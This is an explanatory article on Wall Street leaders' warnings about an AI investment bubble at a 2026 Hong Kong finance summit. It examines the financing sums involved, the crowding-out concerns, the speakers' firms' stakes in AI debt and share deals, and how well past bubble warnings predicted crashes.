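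Xiao, a deputy head of China's National Financial Regulatory Administration, was relaxed about bubbles in themselves. According to 每日经济新闻, he told the summit that nearly every major technological revolution had produced bubbles. Some never burst, he said, and others burst without causing a recession, because the new technology made the economy more productive. He added that these gains often take years or decades to arrive.

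Gerry Grimstone, a former British investment minister, had used American railways to make a similar point in Shanghai on 16 October. Investors built far more railway than the country needed and the market crashed, but steadier growth followed, according to 第一财经's *金立群对话英国前投资大臣* (2026). This is more reassuring for a finance ministry than for someone who bought railway shares at the peak, since the later growth may have benefited whoever bought the track cheaply.

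### How soon will AI pay off?

Pick took the longest view of the speakers. He said the build-out was probably in the second inning of a nine-inning baseball game, according to *投資峰會丨大摩CEO料未來十年AI資本支出達117萬億*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. He estimated that companies had committed or spent $2 trillion to $3 trillion of an eventual $10 trillion to $15 trillion.

Pick's spending range covers seven to twelve years, so it does not support Roman's $10 trillion of financing over five years. Spread over ten years, it averages $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year, or $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion in five years. The industry would have to spend at least $13.5 trillion in those five years to need $10 trillion of outside financing. Pick, one of the summit's best-known optimists, expected the leading hyperscalers to spend $800 billion to $1 trillion a year. That is not far above the $730 billion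 forecast for 2026 and well below what the rating agency S&P expects for the rest of the decade.

Pick argued that the $15 trillion was manageable by comparing it with the value of all the companies in the S&P 500, about $70 trillion. Roman disagreed, comparing $2 trillion a year with a $12 trillion bond market. Neither comparison is a good measure of how much new money investors have available, because nobody can spend the value of the stock market on data centres. Shareholders who want to put money into AI have to save it, borrow it or sell something to another investor.

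Pick also expected AI to add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to US economic growth. If that lasted ten years, the economy of about $32 trillion would be 5% to 7% larger than otherwise, an extra $1.6 trillion to $2.3 trillion a year. Investors who put in $10 trillion to $15 trillion and want to earn 10% a year need $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in annual profit. That is between two fifths and nearly all of the American gain, although some of the profit would come from sales abroad. Workers and customers usually get a large part of the benefit from a new technology, so Pick could be right about growth while many investors are disappointed. 财联社's *大摩CEO：未来十年AI资本支出或高达15万亿美元！* (2026) likewise concluded that the question for investors was now who could recover the cost.

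Jonsson doubted the AI companies' timetable. Jin10 paraphrased her as saying that their expectations about adoption and commercial returns did not fully match what was happening in practice. The article does not include her evidence or the size of the gap.

A gap would be expensive even if it eventually closed. An investor who wants 10% a year should pay about 25% less for the same profit if it arrives three years later than planned. A company that borrowed to build also has to pay interest during those three years, and may have to refinance before customers arrive. Jonsson's concern therefore supports Roman's warning as well as Connaughton's, though Jin10 does not report her making that connection.

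### Do share prices assume too much?

Pinto, JPMorgan's vice chairman, believed in AI but thought its revenue would follow a "positive, slow curve", less steep than the market was pricing in. He said the AI sector could have a correction, and that other highly valued companies connected with AI could then come under pressure.

The difference between a steep and a slow growth curve can be large. Revenue that grows 40% a year for five years ends up 5.4 times as high. At 25% a year, which most companies would still be very happy with, it ends up 3.1 times as high. Investors who paid for the faster growth would own a company worth about 43% less than they expected, if they still valued each dollar of revenue the same.

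Johnson, Franklin Templeton's chief executive, was concerned about how technology companies make money. She said the AI investment cycle might already show signs of overexpansion, according to Jin10. The big technology platforms, which used to need little equipment and had plenty of spare cash, were now spending heavily on physical assets.

Profits are slow to reflect this change because companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. If a company pays $60 billion in cash for servers it expects to use for six years, its profit falls by only $10 billion in the first year. If it buys the same amount every year, the annual charge against profit rises by $10 billion a year until it reaches $60 billion in the sixth. Until then, the company's shares look cheaper relative to its earnings than to its cash flow after equipment purchases.

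Johnson's point therefore weakens one of the main arguments against a bubble, that the largest technology companies trade at modest multiples of earnings. Newtalk, relaying a Bloomberg report, put the average for the five largest at about 23 times expected earnings, compared with about 65 times at the 2000 peak. Some of those expected earnings will not last unless revenue grows enough to cover the rising charges. The whole market also looked expensive on a longer view, according to the same report. The S&P 500 traded at about 41 times its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, close to the record of 44 set in 1999.

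Jin10 listed Marks among the worried asset managers because he called AI a crowded trade, meaning that so many investors have made the same bet that they would have few buyers left if they all tried to sell at once. But he also said that scepticism was growing and that the recent fall was making investors look at the risks again, and for Marks that is mostly good news.

Howard Marks told Bloomberg in October that AI was not yet a full bubble, because investors stop worrying in a real one and Wall Street was constantly discussing the danger. According to 金融界's *霍华德·马克斯谈美股回调* (2026), he told CNBC on 30 October, while technology shares were falling sharply, that occasional setbacks were healthy and that the dangerous time is when everyone believes nothing can fail.

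This is partly true, but public worry is an unreliable safeguard. Investors can talk about a bubble every day and still keep their shares because they expect to sell before everyone else. Worried investors do much more to restrain prices if they sell.

Zhao, who runs the trading firm Citadel Securities, doubted that anyone could settle the argument about prices. He said people's ability to know AI's revenue potential was "very, very limited", because nothing like it had happened before. He thought investors were realising how little they knew while very large sums were at stake, rather than suddenly turning against AI.

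This could explain why AI shares move so much on modest news. If a company will be worth $4 trillion if its technology succeeds and nothing if it fails, an investor who sees a 25% chance of success would value it at $1 trillion, ignoring the wait. If a disappointing report leads that investor to lower the estimate slightly, to 20%, the value falls by a fifth to $800 billion, even though nobody could have estimated the chance accurately.

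### Could AI starve other companies of money?

Pick thought the AI industry's demand for capital might squeeze out financing for good companies' projects in other fields, according to Jin10. Xiao made the same argument in more detail. AsiaOne's *AI investment is becoming overly concentrated, Chinese official says* (2026), another Reuters story, reported that he made his remarks at the summit. 每日经济新闻 and Caixin also reported this, and a Caixin reporter photographed him there.

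Xiao said that money was pouring into technology and leading companies, which raised their debts and might lead them to expand too fast. This concentration had a "crowding-out effect on traditional industries". Those industries had to pay more to borrow, so they could invest less in production, and lending to them became riskier. He wanted governments to prepare policies for this.

Economists have long made the same argument about government borrowing. Savers have a limited amount to lend in a given year. If AI companies offer them 7%, a steelmaker that used to borrow at 6% may have to offer more. Suppose it is planning a $1 billion plant that would earn 7% a year. Borrowing at 6%, the company would make $10 million a year after interest. At 7.5%, it would lose $5 million a year, so it wouldn't build the plant. It would also pay more each time it refinanced its old debts.

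Before the summit, Jin Liqun, the first president of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, had raised the same concern at the Shanghai conference where Grimstone spoke. He compared the leading AI laboratories to black holes that draw in society's resources, and said they were raising other industries' financing costs through the bond market.

The evidence from American bonds that AI is crowding out other companies is not very strong. If it were seriously doing so, those companies' credit spreads should have widened too, but in October the average spread for investment-grade companies was still low compared with past decades. Lenders seem to have been charging AI borrowers extra and treating the others much as before.

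Crowding out could still happen in other ways. AI construction was adding to inflation, which encouraged the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates for everybody. Xiao noted that AI investment pushes up the prices of the materials and equipment that companies use, though he thought weaker investment elsewhere might offset this. Small businesses that borrow from banks could also be losing out without any effect on bond spreads. Neither Reuters nor 每日经济新闻 quotes Xiao on how much borrowing costs had risen.

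Some crowding out would also be desirable. If a data centre earns more than a steel plant, the economy gains when savers fund the data centre. But if AI earns less than lenders expected, the country is left with half-empty data centres and without the steel plant it could have built instead.

Roman feared that lenders would eventually fail to keep up with AI's needs, while Pick and Xiao worried about what happens to everyone else as long as lenders do keep up. Both could happen, one after the other. If lenders then panicked and pulled back from AI, the companies it had crowded out might find it easier to borrow again, unless the panic made lenders avoid them too.

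### Was it really asset managers against banks?

Jin10 grouped Gray with the bankers. If he is counted as an asset manager instead, six asset managers spoke about AI, including Roman and Connaughton, and five of them sounded cautious. Of the three bankers, Solomon was optimistic, Pinto thought a correction was possible, and Pick was somewhere in between. Asset managers therefore still look more cautious than the bankers, but much less uniformly than in Jin10's account.

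Even this comparison depends on a few doubtful judgements. Marks could reasonably be counted among the calmer leaders. Pick was optimistic about growth, but he gave some of the gloomiest market figures of the day. He said at least 60% of the shares in the Russell 3000, an index covering nearly the whole US market, had fallen 20% from their highs, and he warned that the risk of rare but severe losses might be growing.

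The sources are also uneven. Johnson, Jonsson and Marks appear only in Jin10's paraphrase, in an article written around the idea of a split. 예, reporting from the hotel for a Korean newspaper, described finance chiefs as generally positive about company earnings and AI demand but wary of market uncertainty. The speakers discussed here make up only about 4% of the roughly 280 leaders the Hong Kong government counted at the summit, and journalists tend to quote people who say something striking.

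At the 2025 summit, a year earlier, Pick and Solomon were the ones warning that share prices might fall. Pick said investors should welcome "drawdowns, 10% to 15%" if they did not come from a wider economic shock, Saini and Nishant reported for Reuters. Bankers are evidently willing to sound cautious in Hong Kong even when the market is at record highs.

Their calmer tone in 2026 may partly reflect shares having become cheaper relative to earnings. Pick said the main US indices had risen about 10% since January. Goldman's researchers put growth in American corporate earnings for 2026 at 36%, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). If both figures are roughly right, investors were paying about a fifth less for each dollar of earnings than at the start of the year. But the same researchers expected earnings growth to slow to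 11% in 2027, so the comparison will probably become less favourable.

The speakers were also answering somewhat different questions. Solomon talked a good deal about whether companies could raise money, and a week later he still said that demand for investment in AI infrastructure was very strong, according to 东方财富网's *高盛CEO：AI基建融资需求依旧旺盛* (2026). Johnson and Jonsson asked whether the money would earn enough once spent. Companies can easily raise money for projects that turn out badly, so all three may be right.

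Gray and Roman, who shared a stage, came closest to disagreeing directly. Gray expected the boom to slow, while Roman expected something to break, so they differed mainly on whether lenders would pull back gradually enough for AI companies to adjust.

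## What did the speakers' own firms stand to gain or lose?

Pimco had put about $28 billion of its clients' money into bonds for two AI data-centre projects, and had reportedly sold about half of them by the time Roman spoke. Bain Capital backed an OpenAI venture, Blackstone was lending for Anthropic's chips, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were selling Anthropic's shares. All five firms therefore had reasons to prefer one view of AI to another, but these often conflicted. For example, Roman's warning could help Pimco get better terms on its next loan but also lower the price of the bonds it still held.

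### How each kind of firm makes money

Pimco invests its clients' savings in bonds. The clients receive the interest and pay Pimco a yearly fee based on the size of their investment. At an illustrative fee of 0.4%, Pimco would earn $40 million a year on $10 billion of bonds. It earns more if its funds do well and attract new money. When lenders are scarce, it can ask borrowers for more interest and stronger guarantees, which makes its funds more attractive to investors.

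A private equity firm such as Bain Capital usually keeps around a fifth of the profit when it sells a company. If it buys a business for $1 billion and sells it for $1.6 billion, its share of the $600 million profit is $120 million. If it pays $1.2 billion instead, its share is $80 million. So it wants low prices when buying and high prices when selling, and a large firm is usually doing both.

A bank earns a fee when it arranges a loan or a share sale. It normally passes the loan or shares on to investors, so its profit depends much more on whether the deal happens than on how the investment turns out ten years later. It can lose money if investors won't buy what it has promised to sell.

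### Pimco's Michigan and Louisiana deals

Late in 2025, Bank of America was looking for lenders to a $16 billion data-centre campus in Saline Township, Michigan, that Oracle would rent for its work with OpenAI. According to a Bloomberg account carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Dan Ivascyn, Pimco's chief investment officer, was willing to be the anchor investor. An anchor investor commits to a large part of a deal early, which encourages others to join. But Ivascyn wanted a higher yield and long-term bonds that would last as long as Oracle's lease, while the bank and the developer, Related Digital, preferred shorter and cheaper debt.

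Other investors showed interest in the cheaper version, but banks had already lent billions for Oracle-linked data centres, and some were struggling to sell those loans. A few months later, Bank of America returned and accepted Pimco's terms, though the developer got the right to repay early in a form that protected Pimco's return.

Pimco bought about $10 billion of the bonds in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Greenberg Traurig (2026), the law firm that represented Pimco, put the total debt at $14 billion and confirmed that Pimco's funds were the biggest buyer. Related Digital (2026) announced that it and funds run by Blackstone were providing the equity, which would be about $2 billion if the debt covered the rest of the cost. Roman's firm was therefore lending to a project in which Jon Gray's firm, Blackstone, had invested equity, so Blackstone's investors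 would lose their money before Pimco's if the project failed.

Matching the bonds' term to the lease removes one of the main dangers in data-centre lending, because the owner never has to refinance while Oracle is still paying rent. But longer bonds move more in price when yields change. For example, a 20-year bond paying 7% loses about 10% of its value if investors start asking for 8%, while a five-year bond loses about 4%. Pimco's funds have to report such a loss even if Oracle never misses a payment.

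Pimco had made an even larger loan in October 2025, for a Meta data centre in Louisiana. It held about $18 billion of the $27 billion debt when the bonds were first priced, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta’s data center debt* (2025). Within about a week, the price rose above 110 cents on the dollar, giving Pimco a paper profit of roughly $2 billion. Meta had agreed to compensate investors for some losses if the building was worth less than a set value when Meta ended its lease early or chose not to renew it. Roman later told Bloomberg TV that Pimco had found the debt "incredibly attractive" and that "we flexed our size".

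Ivascyn has a team of 30 to 40 people overseeing AI infrastructure investments and approves every deal himself. Christian Stracke, Pimco's president, said the firm takes a leading role only where it can "structure the deals and drive the terms". In June, Stracke told the Chinese business newspaper 第一财经 that AI was definitely an opportunity and that the firm tested each loan against weak demand for AI and rising vacancies. He considered large, high-quality projects safer than speculative ones with many tenants.

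The executives were already warning about AI while they made these loans. Ivascyn said earlier in 2026 that Pimco did not want to be "overweight" in the sector, meaning to hold a larger share of it than the market does, because nobody knew how companies would make money from AI. Roman's November warning was consistent with what his firm had been saying for months.

### Sales, hedges and refusals

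By the end of October, Pimco had sold about half of its position in each project, according to *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收*, 杨's Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. 杨 cites regulatory filings for this figure, so it is better supported than most of the article, which relies on unnamed sources. The summary wrongly dates the Meta deal to 2024 and gives $18 billion as the size of the whole deal, when that was only Pimco's part.

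| Deal | Pimco's part | Later action |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Louisiana | About $18 billion of bonds | Sold about half |
| Oracle, Michigan | About $10 billion of bonds | Sold about half |
| SpaceX financing | $4 billion | None reported |
| Broadcom chips for Anthropic | Declined | |
| SoftBank junk bonds, about $11 billion | Declined | |
| Oracle-linked loan, New Mexico | Declined | |

The Anthropic deal that Pimco declined may have been an earlier financing rather than the $63 billion one announced just before the summit, since 杨 reports that Broadcom-related bonds were already trading at about 96 cents.

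杨 wrote that Pimco sold while prices were fairly high. The evidence supports this well for the Meta bonds. Pimco sold about $3 billion of them within six to eight months, at more than their face value. The Oracle sales are less clear. Advisor Perspectives reported that Pimco still held about $10 billion of the Michigan debt in late July. By then the price had fallen from 98.7 cents on the dollar at issue to about 95. The article may simply have repeated the size of the April purchase. If its figure was current, Pimco sold its half later and probably for less than the issue price, though it may still have made a profit because it had bought both sets of bonds at a discount.

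The Michigan bonds had fallen to about 88 cents on the dollar by the end of October. If Pimco still held bonds with a face value of $5 billion, they were worth about $535 million less than at the issue price. Pimco had roughly halved its loss by selling half its holding, but it remained one of the largest bondholders in both deals.

Pimco had also hedged against interest rates, according to Jin10. An investor can do this by betting that government bond prices will fall, which pays off when yields rise and offsets some of the loss on the data-centre bonds. Such a hedge doesn't help if investors lose confidence in Oracle and the credit spread widens while government yields stay the same. So the hedges suggest that Pimco was worried about a rise in US rates, the first of Roman's three triggers, but they are little evidence of its view of AI.

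### What Pimco published after the summit

Two weeks after Roman spoke, Pimco's strategist Lotfi Karoui published a rather hopeful note on AI bonds. On 10 November, investment-grade bonds for data centres leased to hyperscalers yielded about 1.46 percentage points more than the same tenants' other bonds, down from nearly 1.8 points in late September. Karoui expected the gap to narrow further because permit problems and rising costs were delaying construction, which reduced the supply of new bonds. Pimco thought the hyperscalers would cut or postpone some of their spending, which investors expected to exceed $1.2 trillion a year over the next two years.

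If Karoui is right, companies won't need to raise money as quickly, so Roman's breaking point will come later or not at all. A narrower gap would also raise the price of the bonds Pimco still owned. But the recovery was not yet secure. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026), relaying Reuters, reported on 2 December that AI bonds had been falling along with shares since October and that data-centre debt was hit hardest.

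Pimco's note of 25 November, reported by 财联社, was gloomier, since it recommended Treasuries and other high-quality bonds as protection against AI-related shocks. Clarida, Balls and Ivascyn (2026) had made a similar argument in *Rupture and Resilience*, the firm's yearly outlook, in June. They named AI investment among the forces that could produce very different economic futures and so reward high-quality bonds. They wrote that investors could build good bond portfolios yielding 5% to 7%, comparable to the long-run return on shares but with less volatility. They also expected central banks to cut rates in future downturns, which would push bond prices up as shares fell.

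This works only while inflation is low enough for the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. It is also what one would expect from a company that sells bond funds. Every pension fund that moves money from shares to bonds is a possible client, so Pimco probably gains more from a general fear of AI shares than from a slightly higher yield on its next data-centre loan.

But Pimco also published calmer views on AI. In mid-2026 it argued that the pressure from AI borrowing was real but likely to build slowly, and that this pressure did not explain the recent rise in yields. Pimco was similarly calm in its September note on government yields. A lender trying to scare off competitors would have had little reason to publish either note.

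Karoui was more worried about an unwinding of AI capital spending than about too much borrowing. On a podcast described in ION Analytics' *PIMCO multi-asset credit strategist on the AI infrastructure buildout versus adoption*, he named it as the top risk to markets and the economy. He expected it to make money harder to raise and cause share prices to fall. People would then feel poorer and probably spend less.

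### Bain Capital as an owner and seller

According to Canton (2026), in *Bain's Max de Groen*, Bain Capital is one of several private equity firms backing the OpenAI Deployment Company, a venture to bring OpenAI's technology into businesses. Bain's return on the investment depends on how quickly ordinary companies adopt AI. That gives the firm a reason to be hopeful about AI, although Connaughton could believe in this venture and still think other AI companies were overpriced.

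Bain Capital has also invested in Bridge Data Centres, an Asian data-centre operator. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund* cited Bain Capital's $5 billion stake sale in the company as a sign that private equity firms now treat data centres as assets they can easily trade. A seller of data centres wants confident buyers, so warning of a bubble would be unhelpful until the sale is complete. Afterwards, the firm might welcome the chance to buy at lower prices.

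Zhu Jia, a partner who chairs Bain Capital's business in Greater China, sounded more hopeful than Connaughton when Caixin interviewed him in August. He saw many undeveloped uses for AI, and thought the question of a bubble would depend on whether companies met the market's expectations for adoption. He said businesses would need time to use AI on a large scale, weak companies would disappear along the way, and the long-term winners were still undecided.

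Zhu and Connaughton still agreed on most of this. Both wanted to know whether AI companies would justify their prices, and both expected some to fail. Zhu focused more on the opportunities and Connaughton on the high valuations. Zhu spoke before the October sell-off, which may partly explain the difference in tone.

### Blackstone and Anthropic's chips

Blackstone's interest was clearer. On 26 October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced the $63 billion financing for Anthropic. A new company will borrow the money, buy AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. The three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which is repaid first if the new company fails. Blackstone is providing the committed part of the second-lien debt, which is repaid next, so its own contribution is much smaller than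 $63 billion.

李's *博通联手黑石筹资600亿美元，为Anthropic等AI公司铺路算力* relayed a Bloomberg report of an early October plan for $42 billion in senior debt and $18 billion in junior debt. Blackstone's funds were to supply $9 billion of the junior debt. The final amounts may be different, since the total grew by $3 billion.

Broadcom has promised to cover losses if the equipment falls in value, up to the amount of the first-lien debt. Blackstone therefore takes more risk than the senior lenders. Under the October plan, if the company could repay only $50 billion of its $60 billion debt, the senior lenders would get all their $42 billion back. The junior lenders would share the other $8 billion and lose more than half their money.

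Blackstone wants to be well paid for that risk. Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* that Anthropic was offering it a total return of more than 10%, and linked the offer to the rising cost of financing AI infrastructure. On $9 billion, a 10% return is $900 million a year, most of which would go to Blackstone's investors.

The firm had several other investments that depended on AI's growth. It had already joined the investment firm Apollo in a $35 billion financing of Anthropic's computing, according to IT之家's *630亿美元！华尔街银行与黑石为Anthropic采购博通AI芯片提供融资* (2026). In August, it and five other financial institutions joined Nvidia in a plan to raise more than $500 billion for the AI industry, 李 reported.

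Gray told the summit that demand for computing gave him comfort, and Blackstone was relying on that demand to get its money back. The firm probably knows a good deal about it from its tenants and borrowers, but Gray also had a reason to reassure other investors, because his funds need them to buy the rest of the debt and, eventually, the data centres.

### The banks and the share sales

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had lead roles in Anthropic's share sale and important roles in SpaceX's June listing, according to Jin10. Jin10 put the SpaceX sale at $86.2 billion, more than the $75 billion usually reported. Both figures are probably right, because the difference is about 15%, the usual size of the extra allotment that underwriters may sell when demand is strong.

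Underwriters normally keep a percentage of the money they raise. At a hypothetical 1% fee, the banks involved would have shared about $860 million from the SpaceX sale and about $810 million from Anthropic's $81 billion sale. Morgan Stanley was also arranging part of the loan for Anthropic's chips, and Goldman had advised Related Digital on the Michigan campus.

Anthropic filed for its listing on 26 October and set the price on 18 November. David Solomon and Ted Pick spoke in Hong Kong between those dates, while their banks were preparing to sell the shares. If either had called AI companies overpriced, investors might have asked why his bank wanted them to buy Anthropic. American securities rules also limit what underwriters can say about a company during a sale, so neither could have discussed Anthropic freely.

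Solomon's optimism is less informative than it would have been from somebody with nothing to sell. Pick's warnings about crowding out and severe losses are more interesting because neither would help sell AI shares.

### Was Roman talking up his own business?

Roman's warning may reflect honest concern, but it could also help Pimco get the higher yields a lender wants. If other lenders become more nervous about AI, Pimco will have fewer competitors for the next Oracle deal and can ask for better terms. Pimco's size makes this quite realistic, since Bank of America had already come back to it once.

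Wider spreads would hurt Pimco too, at least at first. Suppose it still held $14 billion of the Meta and Oracle bonds, half of what it bought, and investors began demanding half a percentage point more in yield. If these were 20-year bonds, they would lose about 5% of their value, or $700 million. Pimco could lend another $14 billion at the higher rate, but that would earn only an extra $70 million a year, so making up the loss would take ten years. If Pimco kept the old bonds until the borrowers repaid them, the loss would disappear and the extra interest would be a clear gain. But clients can leave its funds before then, and those who do would take the loss.

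Pimco's trades are better evidence of what it believed than Roman's remarks are, because the firm gave up future interest when it sold bonds and turned down deals. The trades suggest that by October Pimco thought it owned too much AI debt at the prices then available, but they don't show that it expected a crash. If it had, it would hardly have kept half of its bonds and lent another $4 billion to SpaceX.

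Pimco also had ordinary reasons to sell. It had bought $18 billion of debt tied to one building project, a lot even for a firm of its size, and the price soon rose well above what it had paid. Many managers would have taken some of the profit even if they weren't particularly worried about AI. Pimco may also have refused those three deals because of their terms, since it had always wanted to set the terms itself.

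Blackstone's agreement to lend supports Gray's optimism about demand, because the firm ranks behind the senior lenders and would lose money before they did if Anthropic stopped paying. But a lender earning 10% can accept a fair chance of losing money, so Gray could have made the loan without thinking it was safe.

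## How well do warnings like these predict a crash?

A warning that share prices will fall "eventually" has little predictive value, because they fall steeply every few years whether or not anyone has warned of it. A very fast rise in prices is a better guide. Among American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years, about half crashed within the next two, usually after rising further. In the month after Roman and Connaughton spoke, AI shares had some of their worst days in years, but AI companies kept raising enormous sums. This is too little evidence to show whether either man was right.

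### What a testable forecast needs

A forecast is easy to check if it names an event, a size and a date, such as a prediction that the S&P 500 will close at least 20% below its high before the end of 2027. Neither Roman nor Connaughton gave a size or a date, so markets could rise for ten years without proving either of them wrong. Roman did mention five years, but he was referring to the $10 trillion of financing, not to the breakage.

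A prediction that a crash will happen eventually is also nearly sure to come true. If the chance of a crash is 10% in any one year, the chance of at least one is 41% over five years and 88% over twenty. Such a prediction doesn't help an investor decide whether to sell this year, because the investor needs to know whether this year's chance is higher than usual.

Warnings can still be useful without a date. If an engineer finds that the lorries crossing a bridge are heavier than its design allows, the owner should close a lane, even though the engineer can't say when the bridge will fail. Roman may have meant his remark as this kind of warning. But the engineer knows how much weight the bridge can take, and a bond market has no such fixed limit.

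A warning should change an investor's mind less if people often give such warnings when no crash follows. Suppose the chance of a crash in the next two years is 20%, and well-known financiers issue warnings before 90% of crashes but also in 70% of periods without one. A warning would then raise the estimated chance of a crash only to about 24%. These percentages are invented, but financiers do warn of trouble very often.

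### How often does a fast rise end in a crash?

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested Eugene Fama's claim that nobody can reliably identify a bubble in advance. They sorted listed American companies into 48 industries and looked for every case between 1928 and 2012 in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They left out industries that were only recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% within the next two years.

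"Bubbles for Fama" found 40 industry run-ups, 21 of which ended in a crash. The odds rose with the size of the run-up. Industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points crashed about 20% of the time, rising to 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150.

The two-year limit makes this a demanding test. Greenwood and colleagues chose it partly so that nobody could call an industry a bubble in 1996 and claim to have been right when it crashed in 2000. It also means they did not count a slow decline over four years as a crash.

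Fama was still right about average returns. Across all 40 run-ups, shares rose by 7% over the following year and were back at their starting level after two years, about the same as the whole market. The industries that crashed lost 42% over the two years, and the others gained 46%. Software shares met the test three times. They rose another 128% in the two years after August 1978 and another 42% in the two years after October 1992. After March 1999, they rose 59% in 11 months and then lost 60%.

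Timing was poor even for the industries that did crash. Their prices peaked about six months after they first met the test, and by then had risen 30% on average. Someone who sold $100 of borrowed shares when an industry first met the test would have been down $30 at the peak. Precious-metal shares more than doubled after they met the test in December 1979, so someone who made the same bet on them would have lost more than $100 before the crash and would probably have had to give up.

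Forty cases is also a small sample, and many of them are related. Four of the industries that qualified around 1999 and 2000 were part of the same internet boom. Greenwood and colleagues checked their results in other countries and found almost the same proportion of crashes, 53 out of 107 run-ups, though a number of those run-ups also came from the internet boom.

Run-ups were more likely to end in a crash when prices had become more volatile, when the rise had sped up, when companies had issued a lot of new shares, and when young companies had done better than old ones. In the American data, fast sales growth did not help distinguish the run-ups that crashed from those that did not. This weakens the argument that revenue growth justifies the prices of OpenAI and Anthropic.

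The study is hard to apply to AI because AI companies belong to several of its industries. Nvidia makes chips, Microsoft sells software, and Amazon would count as a retailer. OpenAI wouldn't appear, since the study covers only listed companies. But AI companies issued many shares in 2026, when SpaceX and Anthropic raised more than $150 billion between them. If chip makers or another AI-heavy industry had also passed the 100% mark, the study's results would imply roughly even odds of a crash. Those odds would be more useful than a warning that a crash will come "eventually", but they would still be a poor guide to when to sell.

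### Greenspan's warning of 1996

Alan Greenspan gave the best-known warning of this kind on 5 December 1996, when he was Federal Reserve chairman. It took up only a few lines of a long dinner speech on central banking, *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (Greenspan, 1996). He asked "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", but he didn't answer the question or give a date for a crash.

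The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, stood at 6,437 when Alan Greenspan warned of "irrational exuberance", according to Currency Thoughts' *Irrational Exuberance Revisited* (2008). It lost 55 points the next day, but the market then resumed its rise. Elfenbein (2014) calculated in *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18* that a broad index of American shares returned another 114%, including dividends, by its peak in March 2000.

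Investors who sold their shares because of the speech and waited for a crash to buy them back would have paid more than they sold for. The Dow's lowest close after the internet bubble burst was 7,286, in October 2002, and its lowest during the financial crisis was 6,547, in March 2009.

Technology investors had somewhat better reason to heed the speech. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains many technology companies, was at about 1,300 in December 1996, passed 5,000 in March 2000, and dropped to 1,114 in October 2002. Someone who sold technology shares after the speech could have bought them back about 14% cheaper, but would have had to wait almost six years, and the shares nearly quadrupled in the meantime.

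Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Irrational Exuberance, Reconsidered* that the market had not been in a bubble when Alan Greenspan gave his speech in December 1996, ten years earlier. He reasoned that if shares had been too expensive then, they would have given poor returns over the next decade, but returns had not been poor. His result depends on when the decade ended, however. The Dow reached a record 14,165 in October 2007, less than a year after he wrote, and then lost more than half its value by March 2009.

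Robert Rubin, then Treasury secretary, had advised Greenspan not to talk about share prices in public. According to R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now*, Rubin thought such comments were "likely to backfire and hurt your credibility". Speakers who warn of a crash without saying when it will come run much less of this risk, which may be one reason so many leave out the date.

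### What followed the warnings of late 2025?

David Solomon of Goldman Sachs and Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley gave more precise warnings at the previous Hong Kong summit, in November 2025. Solomon said a 10% to 20% fall in share markets was likely "sometime in the next 12 to 24 months". Pick spoke of welcoming "drawdowns, 10% to 15%", but he set no time limit and did not say he expected one.

Two other well-known figures warned about AI that same month. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, expected companies to overinvest and the boom to end in a bust. Mohamed El-Erian, a former chief executive of Pimco who now advises its owner, Allianz, expected investors to lose money on AI.

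| Speaker | Event | Size | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon, November 2025 | Fall in share markets | 10% to 20% | 12 to 24 months |
| Pick, November 2025 | Possible fall in share markets | 10% to 15% | None |
| Christopher Wood, November 2025 | Bust after overinvestment in AI | None | None |
| El-Erian, November 2025 | Losses and "credit accidents", but no systemic shock | None | None |
| Roman, November 2026 | Something breaks in AI financing | None | None |
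| Connaughton, November 2026 | AI bubbles may burst | None | None |

Solomon's forecast came true. The Nasdaq 100 fell by 12% between 29 October 2025 and the end of March 2026 or soon after, according to MarketWatch. It fell by 11% between 2 June and 29 July, and it was 10.4% below its October record when the 2026 summit opened. On 20 November 2026, the S&P 500 closed more than 10% below its high, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). That was just over a year after Solomon spoke, well within his time limit. These falls were also about the size Pick had in mind.

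The forecast was a fairly easy one to make. American shares have fallen by 10% every year or two on average, so a forecaster who repeats it at every summit will usually be right. Acting on the forecast wouldn't have made anyone much money either. After its third correction of the year, the Nasdaq 100 was still 10.9% higher than at the start of 2026. An investor who sold in January to avoid the falls would have been worse off than one who held, until the third week of November, when the index lost the rest of its gain for the year.

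Wood's warning is harder to judge. Austin (2025) reported in *Jefferies' Chris Wood called Japan's crash and the U.S. housing bubble* that Wood told a conference in Kuala Lumpur that companies were in an "AI capex arms race" and that he couldn't see who would make money from the spending. He did not know when investors would lose patience. A year later the hyperscalers were still increasing their spending, so the bust had not come, but investors had become less patient.

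He had also recently sold his Nvidia shares, and a sale is easier to check than an opinion. In early October 2026 the sale looked like a mistake, because the shares were up roughly a quarter for the year. A month later they were up only 1.8%, according to Thoelcke (2026), in *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished*. They fell another 14% on 20 November, and by then the sale looked shrewd.

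Austin introduced Wood as someone who had spotted the internet bubble, Japan's credit bubble and the American housing bubble. That list leaves out any warnings that came to nothing. A forecaster who was right in three of five warnings deserves much more attention than one who was right in three of thirty.

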